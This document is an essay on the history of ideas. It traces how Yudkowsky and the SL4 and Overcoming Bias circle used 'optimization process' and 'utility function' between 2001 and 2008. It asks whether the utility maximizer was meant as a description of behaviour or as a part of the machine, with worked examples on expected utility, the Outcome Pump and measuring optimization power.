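# "Optimization process" in early AI risk writing: was the utility maximizer meant as an outside description?

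## The writers, the texts and three ways to read "utility function"

In early writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, from about 2003 to 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the circle around him used "optimization process" for anything that reliably pushes outcomes into a small part of the range of possibilities, whatever it is made of. They counted natural selection, human minds and future AIs as optimization processes, and some writers added economies.

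The same writers described advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer, meaning a system that chooses, or that an observer can describe as choosing, the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. Utility is a number assigned to an outcome. Natural selection assigns no such numbers, yet they called both it and the AI optimization processes. One could conclude that they used utility only to describe an AI's behaviour from outside, without committing themselves to a view of what the machine would contain.

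The answer affects what could prove the early writers wrong. Suppose an engineer takes apart a dangerous AI and finds nothing in it that scores outcomes. That would count against the writers if they meant the utility function as a part of the machine, but not if they meant it as an outside description.

### Who wrote, and where

Most of the texts come from people connected with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which *Timeline of the rationality community* dates to July 2000. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Other Existential Risks* quotes its stated objectives, which included ensuring "the development of friendly Artificial Intelligence" and preventing harm from unsafe AI. The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean both an advanced AI built to have good effects and the study of how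 to build one.

Early discussion took place on SL4 (short for "shock level four"), a mailing list that Yudkowsky started. One participant, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, remembers Yudkowsky arguing that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know, and then splitting SL4 off from an older list, extropians, to discuss the most shocking material. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the founding of SL4 around 2001, but the timeline dates the first message to 6 February 2000 and is probably right. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list, which usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. This may be one reason why its members so often use "utility function" without saying what they mean by it.

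From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. LessWrong, a community site about human rationality, followed in 2009 and took over his older posts, so citations sometimes credit LessWrong with posts written before it existed. For example, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) cites a post from November 2007 as LessWrong's.

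### The texts and their versions

The main evidence, in order of date:

- June 2001: Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study of what its subtitle calls "benevolent goal architectures".
- September 2003 to October 2004: Yudkowsky's messages to SL4. The most useful are *Constructing volition* (September 2003), on inferring what a person wants; *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (February 2004), on a machine that makes paperclips; *Re: Collective Volition* (June 2004), on whether humans maximize expected utility; and *Re: [agi] A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (October 2004), an exchange with Wei Dai about programs that rewrite themselves.
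- May 2004: Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on what a Friendly AI should aim at.
- June 2006: a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, for a volume edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky announced it as "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", in an email that Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, quoted back to him.
- 23 June 2008: Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity*, an Overcoming Bias post with a short definition of "optimization process".
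- Late 2008: the blog debate with Hanson over how fast an AI could improve itself, which MIRI collected as an ebook in 2013.

The 2001 study, *Creating Friendly AI*, is good evidence for Yudkowsky's views that year but weak evidence for his later ones. When he circulated the 2006 chapter, he asked people who had linked to the study to redirect their links. *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) preserves this request. Bill Hibbard, who wanted to build AI on reinforcement learning, supposed that Yudkowsky had not repudiated everything in the study. In his answer under the same subject line, Yudkowsky (2006) could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, apart perhaps from a standard result he had rederived. He thought some of its criticisms of other methods still held.

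Several of the texts survive in edited copies. The June 2008 post exists in at least three versions. The LessWrong copy has the original title, opening and ending. In the 2013 ebook, the title is *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, and "Intelligence Explosion" also replaces "Singularity" in the body. Hanson and Yudkowsky acknowledge "minor updates, corrections" in their foreword. A later book version has the same title as the ebook version but lacks the opening paragraph, an aside on how Hanson's view differs, and the last few paragraphs.

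The most important sentence for utility functions, "Neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions", is the same in all three versions, but the tone changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he would have to introduce the notion of an optimization process "very quickly", that he would rather have had the whole conversation after more posts on it, and that he had a plane to catch the next day. The book version omits these remarks, so the definition seems settled there, without the signs of haste that Overcoming Bias readers saw. Quotations below follow the 2008 wording.

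*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* now circulates in a reissue under MIRI's name, which is the version quoted here. Yudkowsky dates its contents to May 2004, but he made at least one addition afterwards. He had expected the text to stay current until late June, and he later added in brackets that it had lasted two days. The title is probably later too, since he and his correspondents on SL4 were calling the idea "Collective Volition" in June 2004. It is reasonable to treat the ideas as those of 2004 but to put a little less weight on individual words.

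The SL4 messages come from an archive regenerated in July 2013. Yudkowsky's signature in them has the institute's newer web address, while his June 2006 email to Hibbard, kept separately on a University of Wisconsin site, has the old one. Evidently someone replaced the old address throughout the archive. The archive is therefore not an untouched original, but this change doesn't affect an argument about utility.

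### Preference, utility and expected utility

Ann likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and vanilla better than going without. That is a preference ordering: a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, with no numbers attached. It settles any choice between two certain outcomes. It does not settle a choice between these:

- Gamble A: vanilla for certain.
- Gamble B: a 60% chance of chocolate and a 40% chance of nothing.

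For that Ann needs a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that gambles between outcomes can be compared. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of the probability of the outcome times its utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

If chocolate has utility 10, vanilla 7 and nothing 0, gamble A has an expected utility of 7 and gamble B has 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so Ann should take the vanilla. If vanilla has utility 4 instead, she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but gamble B now has the higher expected utility, 6 to 4. A utility function therefore contains more information than a preference ordering, and a writer who says that a process has a preference ordering has not yet said that it has a utility function.

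The scale is arbitrary. If we double every number in the first version and add 5, the utilities become 25, 19 and 5, gamble A comes to 19 and gamble B to 17, and Ann chooses as before. So the numbers describe how she trades one outcome against another under risk, not how much pleasure she gets. An observer can work them out by watching her choose. If she is indifferent between the gambles when the chance of chocolate reaches 70%, the utility of vanilla must lie seven tenths of the way from that of nothing to that of chocolate. A theorem extends this to any chooser whose decisions meet certain consistency conditions.

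*How to determine your utility function*, a post from the same community, defines the function over entire world histories. The function takes in everything that has happened and will happen and returns one number. According to the post, people have to leave their utility functions somewhat vague, "except if you're trying to build an AI".

### Three readings

When someone calls a system a utility maximizer, there are at least three things the claim could be about.

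- External description: the utility function is an observer's summary of what the system does.
- Internal component: the utility function is a part of the system, which the system consults when it chooses.
- Design ideal: the utility function is what builders should aim at, or what self-improving systems come to approach.

Yudkowsky was aware of the gap between the outside view and the inside view. His September 2003 message, which also uses chocolate and vanilla, observed that most people would make a pragmatic guess about which flavour a person prefers from what the person chose. He then imagined opening up the person's mind-state and finding a likelihood for each possibility and an expected liking for each flavour, which would combine to produce desirabilities for the actions and finally a choice. The guess needs only behaviour, but the likelihoods and likings are parts of a mechanism,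 so an investigator could look for them and fail to find them.

The design ideal resembles the normative standard in ordinary decision theory. The *Decision Theory FAQ*, a primer for the same readership, separates the normative question of what a perfectly rational agent with infinite computing power would choose from the descriptive question of how non-ideal agents such as humans actually choose. Someone can accept expected utility as the normative standard and still deny that any existing creature works that way.

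A thermostat can be described from the outside as maximizing a utility function, even though it has no such function inside it. In the old-fashioned kind, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch at 20 degrees. An observer can give every room temperature a number, highest at 20 and lower on either side, and predict the switch fairly well by assuming that the thermostat maximizes this number. But the strip doesn't score temperatures, make forecasts or compare actions. The observer's function also isn't unique, since a steep fall-off on either side of 20 and a gentle one fit the same switching behavior. A utility function can also serve as a design ideal for the thermostat. A heating engineer might write one that trades comfort against fuel and judge the device by it. With a window open in January, the thermostat will burn fuel all night and score badly. The engineer's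 function is useful for this evaluation, but it isn't represented in the thermostat either.

A traditional chess program contains an explicit evaluation function, which a programmer can point to in the code. The program generates its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a certain depth, then uses the function to score each resulting position. A knight counts for about three times as much as a pawn, and a rook counts for more than a knight. The program plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. If a programmer multiplied the value of a knight by ten, the program would start giving up rooks to save knights.

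Even so, the three readings pick out three different functions in this one program. A spectator who knows only the results would say that it prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and might write 1, ½ and 0. The code counts material. The two come apart whenever the program grabs a pawn and walks into a mating attack that lay beyond its search depth. The design ideal would be a player that always picks the move with the best expected result, and programmers tune the evaluation function towards it. A program that adjusts its own evaluation after each game may get closer to the ideal without anyone having written the ideal into it. (Strictly, the evaluation function is not quite a utility function, since it scores positions along the way and allows for the opponent by assuming good replies, where Ann's calculation used probabilities. It is close enough to show what a component is.)

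An external description summarizes observed cases, so it may fail in conditions nobody has observed. A component remains part of the system in new conditions, and the system will still use it there. Writers who warn about what an unprecedented machine would do in unprecedented circumstances therefore seem to need more than a summary of past cases, but we have to check their texts to see whether they relied on a component or on the design ideal.

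### The argument

The case for the external reading, put as strongly as the vocabulary allows, runs like this:

1. The early texts call evolution, markets and minds optimization processes.
2. Evolution, markets and minds have no explicit utility function.
3. The texts apply the same term, in the same sense, to AI.
4. The utility-maximizer picture of AI adds nothing to calling an AI an optimization process.

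Therefore the utility-maximizer picture was an external description from the start.

"Explicit" in premise 2 leaves room for implicit preferences, which are rankings that can be inferred from what a process produces but are not stated anywhere in it. Premise 3 needs the phrase "in the same sense" because a word's meaning can change between biology and engineering. The first three premises show only that an optimization process need not contain a utility function. A particular one still might, as the chess program does, and premise 4 is meant to address that possibility. The conclusion is about what writers meant at the time, so a later reinterpretation by the same people would not be enough to establish it.

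Some passages make premise 4 look natural. LessWrong's undated wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* describes an artificial general intelligence as "simply an optimization process—a goal-seeker, a utility-function-maximizer", as if the terms were interchangeable. But the entry may be using "utility-function-maximizer" as loosely as "optimization process", or it may be giving "optimization process" the more specific meaning of "utility-function-maximizer" when the subject is AI.

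In 2008, a commenter on *Optimization and the Singularity* asked exactly what the utility function of a self-improving program would be, if it had one. Another replied that this was, "um, an unsolved problem".

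## How the term entered Friendly AI writing

"Optimization process" came late to Friendly AI writing. The earliest known message in which Yudkowsky uses the term dates from January 2004. By then he had been writing about the goals of AIs for years and had published a book-length study of Friendly AI. The older texts use the terms "goal", "subgoal" and "goal system", mostly for parts of a mind.

### Goal systems, 1999 to 2003

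Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined two AIs that shared an architecture and differed in one respect. The first, which he credited to Nick Bostrom, started with a goal token whose content was "maximize joy". The second, his own, had an "Interim Goal System" instead. The comparison makes sense only if a programmer can put goals in or leave them out.

Two years later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky distinguished goals that an observer sees from goals inside a mind. "Goal-oriented behavior" steers the world, or a piece of it, towards one state or a describable set of states. An observer can detect it by noticing that different actions in different circumstances lead to the same result. "Goal-oriented cognition" requires a mind to hold an image of the desired state and another of the actual state, and to choose actions by their predicted results. He reserved the word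 "goal" for a piece of mental imagery.

His example is an adding machine that moves around a mathematical universe. If it encounters the number 62 and adds 5, that proves little, since it may always add 5. If it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, an observer will suspect that it is aiming at 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64. This prediction can be right even if the machine never subtracts anything, because it may have acquired a separate reflex for each number over many generations. In that case, it might encounter 61 and add 8, which would greatly surprise an observer who took it for a maximizer but not one who knew about the reflexes. So two years before his message about chocolate and vanilla, Yudkowsky already had a clear example of an outside description that works for a while and then fails.

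The study gives a numerical example of goal-oriented cognition in which a mind must decide whether to bring about an event A. The desirability of A is 23.75 and that of not-A is 8.94, so the mind chooses A, and the difference of 14.81 becomes A's total desirability. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A then inherits 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. This is expected-utility reasoning under another name. Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the boxes in his diagram literally, because "Goal B" might be a complex of memories and not a data structure. He also wrote that, ideally, a mind with enough computing power could do without subgoals and judge every action directly by how well it is expected to serve the top-level goals. He thought a goal system should regard itself as approximating this ideal.

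The 2001 study therefore contains early forms of the external description, the internal component and the design ideal, and keeps them separate. None of these passages uses the phrase "optimization process". Yudkowsky did use "optimization" in its ordinary sense. In a January 2001 message, he denied that a fitness landscape, a map of how well each possible design does, is open to optimization "in the general case", and added that both intelligence and evolution would be impossible in a universe of maximum entropy. He was already pairing intelligence with evolution, but he still used "optimization" for something that happens on a landscape, not as the name of a kind of thing.

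The contrast between evolution and intelligence is central to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a book chapter not printed until 2007. Evolution has no foresight, so it can't build a complicated system unless each addition is useful immediately. If the genes for five parts of an eye each had an independent 20% frequency, only one creature in 3,125 would be born with all five. Each part has to become common before another can evolve to depend on it. Human designers can plan several components together and prepare for later ones. Yudkowsky already used "process" for both, calling evolution an unintelligent process and humans intelligent processes, but he didn't use "optimization" in the comparison.

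At this stage other people took Yudkowsky to be recommending a structure. In *Novamente goal system* (March 2002), Ben Goertzel described a "MaximizeFriendliness" node in his own planned AI and compared it with Yudkowsky's belief that designers should give an AI a hierarchical goal system with Friendliness at the top.

Yudkowsky came close to the later concept of an optimization process in a September 2002 SL4 message, *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (Yudkowsky, 2002). Under his definition, any physical process shows "nonaccidental achievement" if it develops, other than by accident, towards a goal state that recurs with some regularity across different classes of physical systems. Evolution qualifies because successful reproduction recurs across widely different organisms and explains much of their complexity, but stellar dynamics does not qualify. He then defined intelligence as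 the class of physical systems that produce such achievements by using an internal model of aspects of reality.

This category is nearly as broad as the later one. Yudkowsky said that evolution "can be viewed as" an imperfect version of Bayesian reasoning, the mathematical method for revising expectations in light of evidence. That wording sounds like an outside description. But he still defined achievement by a "goal state", although he put quotation marks around the "goal" of evolution.

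In May 2003 Yudkowsky was still writing about minds and goal systems. In a reply to Hibbard, he admitted that his theory was incomplete. A complete theory, he said, would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, the sensory information available to the AI and the computations the AI knows how to perform. He called this a "naturalistic description". He used the word "naturalistic" again five years later in the title of his account of how he arrived at "optimization process".

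### The first uses, 2004

On 4 January 2004, Perry Metzger, a participant on SL4, was arguing with Yudkowsky about whether evolution would continue among superintelligent minds. Metzger thought competition for limited resources would keep it going. Yudkowsky had replied with a list of further conditions for noticeable selection pressure, such as frequent death and many generations. In a line that Metzger quoted back, Yudkowsky calls intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process".

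"Faster" implies a comparison, and the sentence before it is about natural selection, so the term seems to have covered both evolution and intelligence in its earliest known use. Yudkowsky had written almost the same sentence in the 2002 chapter, where he said that natural selection feeds on variation and uses it up. He went on there to discuss how little humans differ from one another, while in 2004 he went on to compare two optimization processes.

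The term had arrived by January 2004, but he may have coined it earlier, and an older message may still turn up. People on the list were discussing evolution at the time. *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* reprints a message that its author sent to SL4 on the last day of 2003, four days before the January message.

By 15 February Yudkowsky was applying the term to an imaginary AI. Keith Henson had suggested that a machine built to make paperclips might start thinking about what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, expand into report covers, reconsider the whole task of sticking papers together, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of this should matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He added that anyone who wants something else should not build "a paperclip optimization process". He still used the words "mind"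 and "wants" in the sentence just before the one containing the new term.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (May 2004) opens with a "misleading terminology alert". Yudkowsky explains that he still calls his subject an "Artificial Intelligence" or "superintelligence", although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He then mostly keeps the old words but sometimes uses the new term, as when he says that a superintelligence will need a nice task "for that optimization process to carry out".

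Yudkowsky also lists ways to wipe out humanity by accident. One is to build a self-modifying system, such as directed evolution, that keeps no "invariant optimization target". A system can evidently fail to keep its target, and he counts preventing this among the technical problems Friendly AI has to solve. He also mentions utility functions in the paper, though not in the terminology note.

### Yudkowsky's account of 2008

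Yudkowsky told the story of the idea in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 25 September 2008. After he put a draft of the 2002 chapter online, Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked much like his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" was probably too difficult for human engineers, who wouldn't understand it as they built it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse. People who understand flight can build flying machines of many shapes, without the feathers that others suppose are necessary.

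He credited the change to a science-fiction story he had not finished. The story involved a physical effect that worked across time and narrowly restricted what could happen. The effect did not think, and it was not a form of evolution. Until then he had seen human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. The fictional effect gave him a third case, and he generalized from the three to "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

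In the same post, Yudkowsky rejected "goal" as "a mentalistic object". People who hear that an AI has a goal imagine an agent that wants something, and naturally ask whether it has the wisdom to judge between goals or will realize that its goals are not what the programmers meant. He thought these questions "somehow don't translate" if one imagines only a process that squeezes the future. His criticism applies to his own earlier work, because the 2001 study defined a goal as mental imagery. It also described a perfect Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if every programmer was mistaken about what that was.

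The account has weaknesses as history. He wrote it several years after the events and admitted he wasn't sure of their order or even the year. People who had been there had already corrected him once. A commenter under the post recalled that most of this had happened about a year earlier, though they may have meant his whole change of mind about the dangers of AI rather than the new concept.

The messages from the time fit part of the story. Yudkowsky doesn't use the term in the messages of September 2002 and May 2003, but he does in January 2004, so he may have adopted it in the second half of 2003, though two messages without it are weak evidence. However, the account probably exaggerates the break. Yudkowsky remembered his 2002 self as seeing a dichotomy between evolution and intelligence, but in September 2002 he had put both into one category of processes that achieve things other than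 by accident. The story may have given him a cleaner way to state an idea he partly had already.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky referred readers to the Outcome Pump from his 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* for an idea of the device in the story. An Outcome Pump makes a chosen outcome happen without working out how. In his fictional explanation, if C must happen, then B must happen earlier to lead to C, and A must happen before that to lead to B.

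Suppose the device guarantees that a certain letter will be on a desk in Rome on Friday.

1. On Monday there are 10,000 equally likely ways for the week to go. In 1,000 of them someone posts the letter, and in half of those it arrives by Friday. In the other 9,000 nobody posts it, but in 9 of these it reaches the desk anyway, perhaps in a friend's luggage.
2. The device rules out every week in which the letter is not on the desk on Friday. That leaves 500 + 9 = 509.
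3. Someone posts the letter in 500 of the remaining 509. The chance of this happening on Monday has therefore risen from 10% to about 98%.
4. The same reasoning reaches further back. If nobody can post the letter without a stamp, then someone very probably finds a stamp.

In the notation of probability, the device replaces P(A) with P(A | C), the probability of the earlier event given the required outcome:

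P(A | C) = P(C | A) × P(A) / P(C) = (0.5 × 0.1) / 0.0509 ≈ 0.98

The device doesn't forecast anything or compare possible actions, and it has no representation of a letter. The restriction on Friday is enough to make the useful steps likely. A person watching on Monday would see someone find a stamp, address the envelope and walk to the postbox, and might conclude that an intelligent planner was behind this. The device also doesn't restrict how the letter gets there, so if a burglar carries it to Rome in one of the nine unusual weeks, that week remains possible too.

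The Outcome Pump doesn't fit neatly under either the external description or the internal component. It makes no choices, so it has no utility function to consult. It needs only a line between permitted and forbidden outcomes, without any numbers. Yet the target is more than an observer's summary, because changing the required city from Rome to Oslo would change what happens on Monday. A process can therefore have a real target that affects what it does without having any thoughts about it.

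### A warning about minds or a claim about design?

Well before he adopted the term "optimization process," Yudkowsky was trying to stop readers from assuming that AIs would be like people. In the 2001 study he asked what would happen if someone punched an AI on the nose. A human tends to hit back by instinct, but he thought a young AI might only conclude that it should not stand there next time. It would have to work out retaliation from scratch, as a subgoal.

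The older vocabulary made such mistakes easy. In a May 2002 SL4 discussion, a participant objected to treating a Friendly AI as a complex nonlinear dynamical system, arguing that it was "an intelligent being", capable of making choices. Someone who thinks of an AI this way may expect it to have second thoughts about its purpose, as Henson's paperclip machine did, but it is harder to expect this of a "paperclip optimization process".

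The undated LessWrong Wiki entry *Really powerful optimization process* says the phrase is used because "artificial intelligence" can have anthropomorphic connotations, whereas a device that is neither humanlike nor sentient might still affect the future drastically and in precise ways. The entry does not say what such a device would contain.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2004 Yudkowsky called the new name "more accurate", not just less misleading, so he thought it told readers something true about the AI. In 2008 he went further and, later in the same post, described an optimizer with a utility function inside it. Roko, a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, took "optimization process" to be another name for a Bayesian utility maximizer and objected that not every mind is built that way. Another commenter, Shane, replied that he would say the opposite, that not every optimization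 process deserves to be called a mind.

Shane's answer fits the origin of the term better. Yudkowsky needed a concept broad enough to cover human intelligence, natural selection and a fictional physical effect, which share hardly any internal structure. Calling something an optimization process makes a claim about its outcomes but leaves open how it produces them. The term's main use in 2004 was to remove assumptions about humanlike wants and second thoughts, and a writer could use it that way while believing that an AI would contain a utility function, or while having no view on the matter.

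LessWrong's *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, somewhat supports the external reading. It describes optimization as "a viewpoint we take on a process" when assuming the process has a target makes its outcome easier to predict. But he was writing more than twenty years after the first SL4 uses, and the entry also describes an optimization process as searching for actions and plans, which neither natural selection nor an Outcome Pump does in any ordinary sense.

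### "From the start"

The argument for the external reading includes the claim that the utility-maximizer picture was an external description "from the start". If the start is 1999 or 2001, what Yudkowsky wrote then is evidence against this claim. He was describing AIs with goal tokens, mental images of desired states, and desirabilities that pass from one event to another. He did not always call these a utility function, but they were parts of a proposed mind, and he had a separate term for goal-directed behavior as an observer sees it.

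The claim is more plausible if it is dated from 2004, when the term "optimization process" is first on record. Yudkowsky had largely disowned the 2001 study by 2006, so we can't assume he kept its goal system in his later picture of AI. But he could have abandoned that design and still thought an AI would have some other component that scores outcomes. For the external reading to hold from 2004, he would have had to change his view of what an AI contains at about the time he changed his vocabulary. The new term alone doesn't prove that he did, because he chose it to cover things that work very differently inside.

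## Measuring optimization, and who supplies the preferences

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure an optimization process twelve days before he explained how he had arrived at the idea of one. His Overcoming Bias post *Optimization*, which LessWrong dates to 13 September 2008, calculates the power of "a mind or mindlike process" in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power*, a follow-up from October 2008, repeats the calculation and adds conditions for using it. The observer needs the result of the process, a list of possible alternatives, and a ranking of the possibilities. The main difficulty is determining where the ranking comes from.

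### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost every way of arranging its atoms gives no vehicle at all. Even if someone shuffled only the parts of the air conditioner, nearly every result would be a car with no working air conditioner. The finished Corolla is therefore a small target, and optimization power measures how small. The observer counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm:

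OP(*o*) = −log₂ (outcomes that rank at least as high as *o* / all outcomes)

Suppose a factory could assemble a set of parts in 1,024 ways, and it builds one particular car.

- By fuel economy, this car comes fourth from the top. The fraction is 4/1,024 = 1/256, which gives 8 bits.
- By top speed, the same car comes 512th. The fraction is 512/1,024 = 1/2, which gives 1 bit.

Someone assembling the parts at random would do as well on fuel economy once in 256 tries, and on speed half the time. Each extra bit halves the chance, so 20 bits corresponds to a chance of about one in a million.

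The car and the factory are the same in both calculations. The number can't be interpreted until someone decides which ranking is the factory's. *Optimization* uses the process's "implicit or explicit preference ordering". An explicit ordering could be a design brief on the factory wall with fuel economy at the top, while an implicit one is inferred by an observer from the cars. The formula is the same for both, so it can apply to a process that contains no statement of its purpose. This favours reading the utility maximizer as an outside description, at least for the measure itself.

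Another remark in the post comes close to premise 4 of the argument, that the utility-maximizer picture adds nothing. Yudkowsky wrote that the notion of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. People may insist that such a machine is mechanical and not really intelligent, he argued, but they are still dead if it wipes them out. He was describing what a discussion of the danger requires, though, and a writer can leave an AI's internal mechanism out of that discussion without doubting that it has one.

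He counted outcomes instead of adding up utilities because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, as it was for Ann's ice cream. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (29 October 2008), a reply to Hanson, he considered defining a system's intelligence as the average utility it achieves, but these averages can't be compared between systems with different utility functions. An observer can still compare how rare the systems' results are.

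The calculation also depends on what would have happened without optimization. Simple counting treats all 1,024 cars as equally likely, but the parts may fit together more easily in some ways than in others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the simple fraction in the formula with the probability of doing at least as well without optimization. If careless assembly produces one of the four most economical cars a quarter of the time, the factory's car scores 2 bits, not 8.

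### Working out what a process prefers

If nobody knows the ranking, Yudkowsky advises inferring it. The observer uses some of the evidence to infer what the process prefers, uses those preferences to infer how powerful it is, and then predicts what it will do next. To decide whether this is worthwhile, Yudkowsky uses Minimum Message Length, a mathematical version of Occam's razor in which a sender describes events to a recipient in as few bits as possible. The sender can begin the message with a theory, which takes up space, and then leave out whatever the recipient can predict from it. A theory is worth including if it makes the whole message shorter.

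Yudkowsky applied the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An opponent can predict Deep Blue's victory much more easily than its moves or the final position. In a made-up example, Deep Blue plays 100 games against amateurs, and we record only whether it wins each one.

- With no theory, and wins and failures equally likely, each result takes 1 bit. The message is 100 bits long.
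- Suppose it takes 30 bits to state the theory that Deep Blue plays to win and succeeds 99% of the time. Each win then takes −log₂ 0.99, about 0.0145 bits, and each failure takes −log₂ 0.01, about 6.64 bits. For 99 wins and one failure, the results take about 8 bits, so the message is about 38 bits long.

The theory saves 62 bits. After only 20 games, all of them wins, it would not yet save any, since the message would take just over 30 bits with the theory and 20 without it. In October Yudkowsky described this as a budget. Some of the evidence is used to support the hypothesis that an optimizer is present, some to identify its target and some to estimate its power, and the predictions have to save more bits than these use.

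The sender of this message doesn't need to look at Deep Blue's program, and would send the same message if a hidden grandmaster were choosing the moves. A preference inferred this way need not match any part of the machine, as with the earlier chess program, whose code counted material.

An observer may recognize optimization before knowing its ultimate purpose. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien machinery in space with cables made of a flexible, high-temperature superconductor. A human engineer could see that the cables carry electricity extremely well without knowing what the aliens used the electricity for. The engineer judges the cables by a goal that aliens with many different purposes would share.

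A high score is also not always evidence of an optimizer. Yudkowsky called highly optimized events strong evidence for optimization processes, but a commenter on the October post objected that this depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer in the area would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

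### The intentional stance

Yudkowsky wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the message-length criterion "tells us when to take the intentional stance". The term comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Chess computers were one of Dennett's regular examples, since hardly anyone can predict their moves from the wiring.

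Dennett and Yudkowsky both discussed cases in which the stance is available but pointless. Dennett's example was a lectern that supposedly wants to stay exactly where it is, and Yudkowsky's was a coin that always lands heads. It is simpler to say that the coin always lands heads than that it wants to. In Yudkowsky's view, describing a system as an optimizer is more useful than explaining it mechanically when people can disturb it so much that they lose track of its steps but can still predict a narrow result. For example, Deep Blue still wins even though its opponent disturbs it on every turn.

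Yudkowsky twice called this test "epistemic", meaning that it depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. He wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to take the intentional stance towards a human, because it could model the brain like the moving parts of a machine. Describing the same person as an optimizer could therefore be useful to one observer but not to another. This is some of the clearest support in the early texts for the external reading, because an internal component would be there whatever the observer knew or could calculate.

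Dennett went further than Yudkowsky, holding that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the full sense, whatever its internal workings. If Yudkowsky had agreed, he would have counted a preference inferred from behaviour as fully real. But he used the phrase "intentional stance" in passing and did not name Dennett, so his use of it does not show that he accepted the whole position. Researchers at the Singularity Institute cited Dennett in 2012, but for the term "intuition pump".

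### Plans with uncertain results

A ranking is enough to score an outcome that has already happened, but it is not always enough to score a choice whose result is uncertain, as with Ann's gambles. Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that to judge a mind's wisdom in such cases, an observer has to know or infer a utility function for it.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an example with five outcomes, from A, the worst, to E, the best. One plan has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. The other has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Three utility functions that all agree with this ranking give three different answers about which plan is better:

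| Utilities of A, B, C, D, E | Plan with B or D | Plan with A or E |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| −1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

An observer who has a utility function can count plans instead of outcomes. If a mind chooses one of 64 plans and only one other plan has an expected utility at least as high, its choice scores 5 bits. Another utility function that ranks outcomes the same way might put 32 plans, including the chosen one, at or above the chosen plan's expected utility, and the choice would then score 1 bit.

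The observer must also supply the probabilities, and may get them wrong. A card player who folds a strong hand looks foolish to a spectator who doesn't know that she has seen her opponent's cards. Yudkowsky noted that an observer will underestimate a mind with better information, and that the main sign of this is that the mind keeps doing better than the observer expects.

This is a problem for premise 4, because a utility function lets the observer judge such choices, so the utility-maximizer picture adds something to "optimization process". Yudkowsky's sentence reflects the difference, since he uses a utility function for "the mind" and a preference ranking for "the optimization process". However, he let the observer infer both. The external reading can be held without premise 4, but only by accepting that a utility function is a more detailed description.

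Combining utilities with the measure in bits has been awkward. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from the idea that the second-best of three outcomes should score higher if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. One way to achieve this is to measure each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. But the score then depends on which terrible outcomes the observer lists, even ones that have no chance of happening.

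### Does every behaviour maximize something?

If an observer may choose the preferences, it seems that anything could count as a maximizer. Robin Hanson raised this in the first comment under *Optimization*. Without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, he wrote, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences", though he added that this does not seem to be much of a problem in practice. (A prior is the set of probabilities one starts with before seeing the evidence.)

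Yudkowsky replied, also on LessWrong, that a belief about preferences has to predict something in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. He also thought observers already have a reasonable prior. Most things that people usefully describe as optimizers keep the same preferences long enough to be observed repeatedly, and things of the same class, such as humans, often have similar preferences.

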